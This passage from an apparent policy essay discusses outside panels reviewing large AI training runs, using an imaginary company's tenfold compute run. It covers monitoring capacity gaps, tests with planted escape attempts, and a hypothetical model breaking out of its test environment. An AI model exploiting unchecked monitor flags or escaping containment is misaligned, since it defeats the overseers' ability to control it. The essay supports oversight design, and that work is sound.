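The proposals also differ on whether a company must wait for a decision. OpenAI would let a company proceed if the reviewer was late. ARI says a company should halt if people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, and resume only once they settle the question. A slow reviewer could therefore cause a long delay under ARI's rule but not under OpenAI's.

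### An illustration: a run with ten times the compute

The company and all the numbers in this example are imaginary. The company's largest training run so far used 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. Its chief executive asks the board to approve a run of 2 × 10²⁷, which would take 120 days and cost $1 billion.

A year earlier, the board adopted a charter that requires an outside panel to review any training run that would use more than three times the compute of the last one. Like the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the charter includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same model in a run's compute, so managers cannot avoid a review by splitting a run in two. The panel also reviews a smaller run if the model will have new access to outside systems. The chief executive must submit the request ten weeks before the planned start.

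The charter puts the burden of proof on the chief executive. It also requires the panel to count possible losses to people outside the company, which a board that answers to shareholders might leave out.

The panel has five members. The board's independent directors choose two, and a government office draws two by lot from a list of qualified people. Those four choose the chair. Two candidates withdraw, one because he owns shares in the company and the other because he owns shares in a rival that would gain from a refusal. A third left the company's research department eight months ago. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent employees only a narrow technical part of an audit, so she advises the panel on training methods but has no vote. The candidates also state what they already think of the run.

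The panel receives a list of the 180 people working on the run and picks 20 to interview without their managers present. The training, safety and security teams brief it separately, without agreeing on a common account first. The panel can then see where insiders disagree, as the Wise Men could in March 1968.

It also sends the chief executive written questions:

- What do you expect from ten times the compute that you would not get from three times?
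- What did you forecast before the last run, and what happened?
- Which dangerous abilities might appear, how likely is each, and how early in the run?
- What can the model reach while it trains, and how quickly did you notice past breaches?
- Which results would make you stop?
- What would you lose by waiting six months, and how do you know?

A named manager signs each answer. According to one of them, staff review every action that the automated monitors flag as suspicious. Other answers state that models will take 4 million actions a day during training, that the monitors flag 0.5 per cent of actions, and that 12 reviewers can each check 150 flags a day:

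4,000,000 × 0.005 = 20,000 flags

12 × 150 = 1,800 checks

The reviewers could therefore check only 9 per cent of the flags. There may be a good explanation, such as a second model that sorts the flags first, but the panel now knows to ask about the gap. Goldberg questioned DePuy's casualty figures in much the same way.

The panel has six weeks, not counting any time it spends waiting for late papers from the company. If the panel misses its deadline, the board may approve only a first tranche. This default is stricter than OpenAI's and looser than ARI's.

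Each member writes down a provisional verdict before the first interview and a final one before the last meeting. The board also records what it would do without the panel's advice.

The panel can recommend approving the whole run, approving part of it, or refusing. In this case, one member would approve the whole run because she thinks the early tests will reveal little. Another would refuse until the company hires more reviewers. The other three prefer to approve part of the run. The panel's report includes all three positions and identifies who holds each.

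Under the majority's plan, the company must stop for tests after 10 per cent of the run, on day 12, and after 30 per cent, on day 36. At the first stop, the model will have used as much compute as the company's last one, so the testers will know roughly what to expect. The second stop comes at three times as much compute because a model's abilities tend to improve with each multiplication of compute. If the stops were evenly spaced, too much of the improvement would happen before the first test. The tests may still understate the danger, since a partly trained model often performs worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point, and later reinforcement learning can add new skills.

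At each stop, the company's monitors must catch all of 60 escape attempts that testers have planted. Monitors that missed one attempt in 20 would pass this test only about 5 per cent of the time:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

Planted attempts may be easier to spot than a clever model's own, so passing would not prove that the monitors were good enough. The board agrees before training starts that failing would stop the run. The chair and one other member stay on to read the results, so that the company is not the only judge of its own tests.

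A year later, someone who was not on the panel compares its forecasts with what happened. If a member gave a 30 per cent chance that the model would acquire a particular hacking skill, and it did, that one result doesn't show the forecast was bad. But after several reviews, about three in ten of the outcomes to which members gave a 30 per cent chance should have occurred.

### Delay, secrets and the shortage of experts

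Managers would probably object first that rivals will keep training while the panel deliberates. In the example, the review takes place during the ten weeks before the run, while engineers are still preparing, so an approval need not delay the start. If the two stops lasted five days each, they would add about 8 per cent to a 120-day run, and the company could use the chips for other work during them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays of up to several weeks for reasons of their own.

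A refusal could be much more damaging, and a company that accepted one could not be sure that its rivals were being as careful. The panel should consider that damage but ask for evidence of it, because any company can point to a competitor. Only a rule that covered all the leading companies would fully answer this objection. But Sexton, who favours mandatory checks, concedes that agencies such as the FDA can take years, while AI companies release models every few months.

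Trade secrets are easier to protect. Brundage and colleagues describe how companies preparing a merger use "clean teams", people who can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Panel members could read the most sensitive papers on the company's premises and computers. They would need the company's forecasts, test results and monitoring records, but seldom the full details of how the model was built. If a question depended on those details, one member could read them and tell the others whether the company's answer was sound. The board would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter version.

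Finding enough independent experts would be harder. Brundage and colleagues estimate that organisations dedicated to testing frontier AI for safety employ only a few hundred people full time. Many other specialists own shares in the developers, and former employees of a private company may struggle to sell theirs quickly. The testing organisations also depend on the companies for access to future models, which gives them a reason to soften criticism.

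The number of hours needed is small, though. If six companies each made two such requests a year, and every request took five members six weeks, the work would come to:

6 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 360 weeks

That is about eight people working full time, not counting support staff. The main shortage is of people without ties. Not every panel member has to be an AI specialist, and someone who has reviewed safety cases for nuclear plants may spot a weak one more quickly than a specialist would. Dean Ball suggests limiting the share of a reviewing body's staff who have worked in the industry, and a panel could do the same. But its outsiders would need help with technical points, and the people best able to help would often have ties.

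### Weak evidence and weak panels

The panel would depend heavily on evidence from the company, which is the most serious weakness in the example. The panel could repeat a few of the company's tests and compare the answers of managers and engineers. It could also count missing evidence against the request. Brundage and colleagues recommend this for audits when a company refuses access without a good reason, and it especially suits a panel because the company has to justify its request.

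None of this would reliably expose deliberate concealment. Six weeks is about the length of a level 1 audit. The panel would have some of the access of a level 2 audit, but even level 2 auditors have to assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A panel is better at finding optimism, careless arithmetic and bad news that has not reached the board. Johnson's difficulties in 1968 were mostly of this kind.

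A panel might also approve nearly everything without looking closely. In the example, the company pays a fixed fee into a fund before anyone chooses the members, so the fee cannot depend on the verdict. A temporary panel has some advantage over a regular auditor because it has no contract to renew, though its members may hope to be invited again. But it also has less to lose. Under the House bill, a verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. A panel has no licence, so it matters more that its members sign their opinions. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign.

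Finally, the board could ignore the panel's advice. The charter could require the board to answer each recommendation in writing and let the panel publish its verdict, much as OpenAI wants companies to respond publicly to CAISI's findings. It could also require approval from two-thirds of the independent directors for any run the panel opposed. The directors would still be responsible for the decision.

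These rules would do little at a company whose chief executive controls the board, since a board can usually repeal a charter it has adopted. A company that wanted to be bound by the rules would need to give power over the charter to someone else, such as a regulator or a court.

### When a standing body would do better

A panel suits a large decision that comes up once or twice a year. Dean Ball points out that companies update their models almost weekly, and nobody could convene five outsiders each time. A standing body would also know what a company had promised before its last run and could compare its answers with its rivals'. ARI proposes giving each developer a permanent team of examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

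A permanent body also has drawbacks. Examiners who work with the same managers for years may come to share their outlook, so ARI would rotate the examiners. Sexton warns that a White House could use a government body's power over releases for reasons other than safety. An outside panel can bring in people who have not worked with the company before, but they will spend much of their six weeks learning what permanent examiners already know.

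Permanent examiners could watch every run, keep their own records and give them to a temporary panel when a company asked for an unusually large increase. The panel would then depend less on the company's evidence, and it could check the examiners' judgement. This would probably work better than either group alone, but the examiners would need continuous access, which Brundage and colleagues did not expect to be practical before 2027.

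In an emergency, only the standing body would be of much use. If the imaginary company's model broke out of its test environment on day 40, three of the panel's five members would already have left, and the other two would have no power to stop the run.
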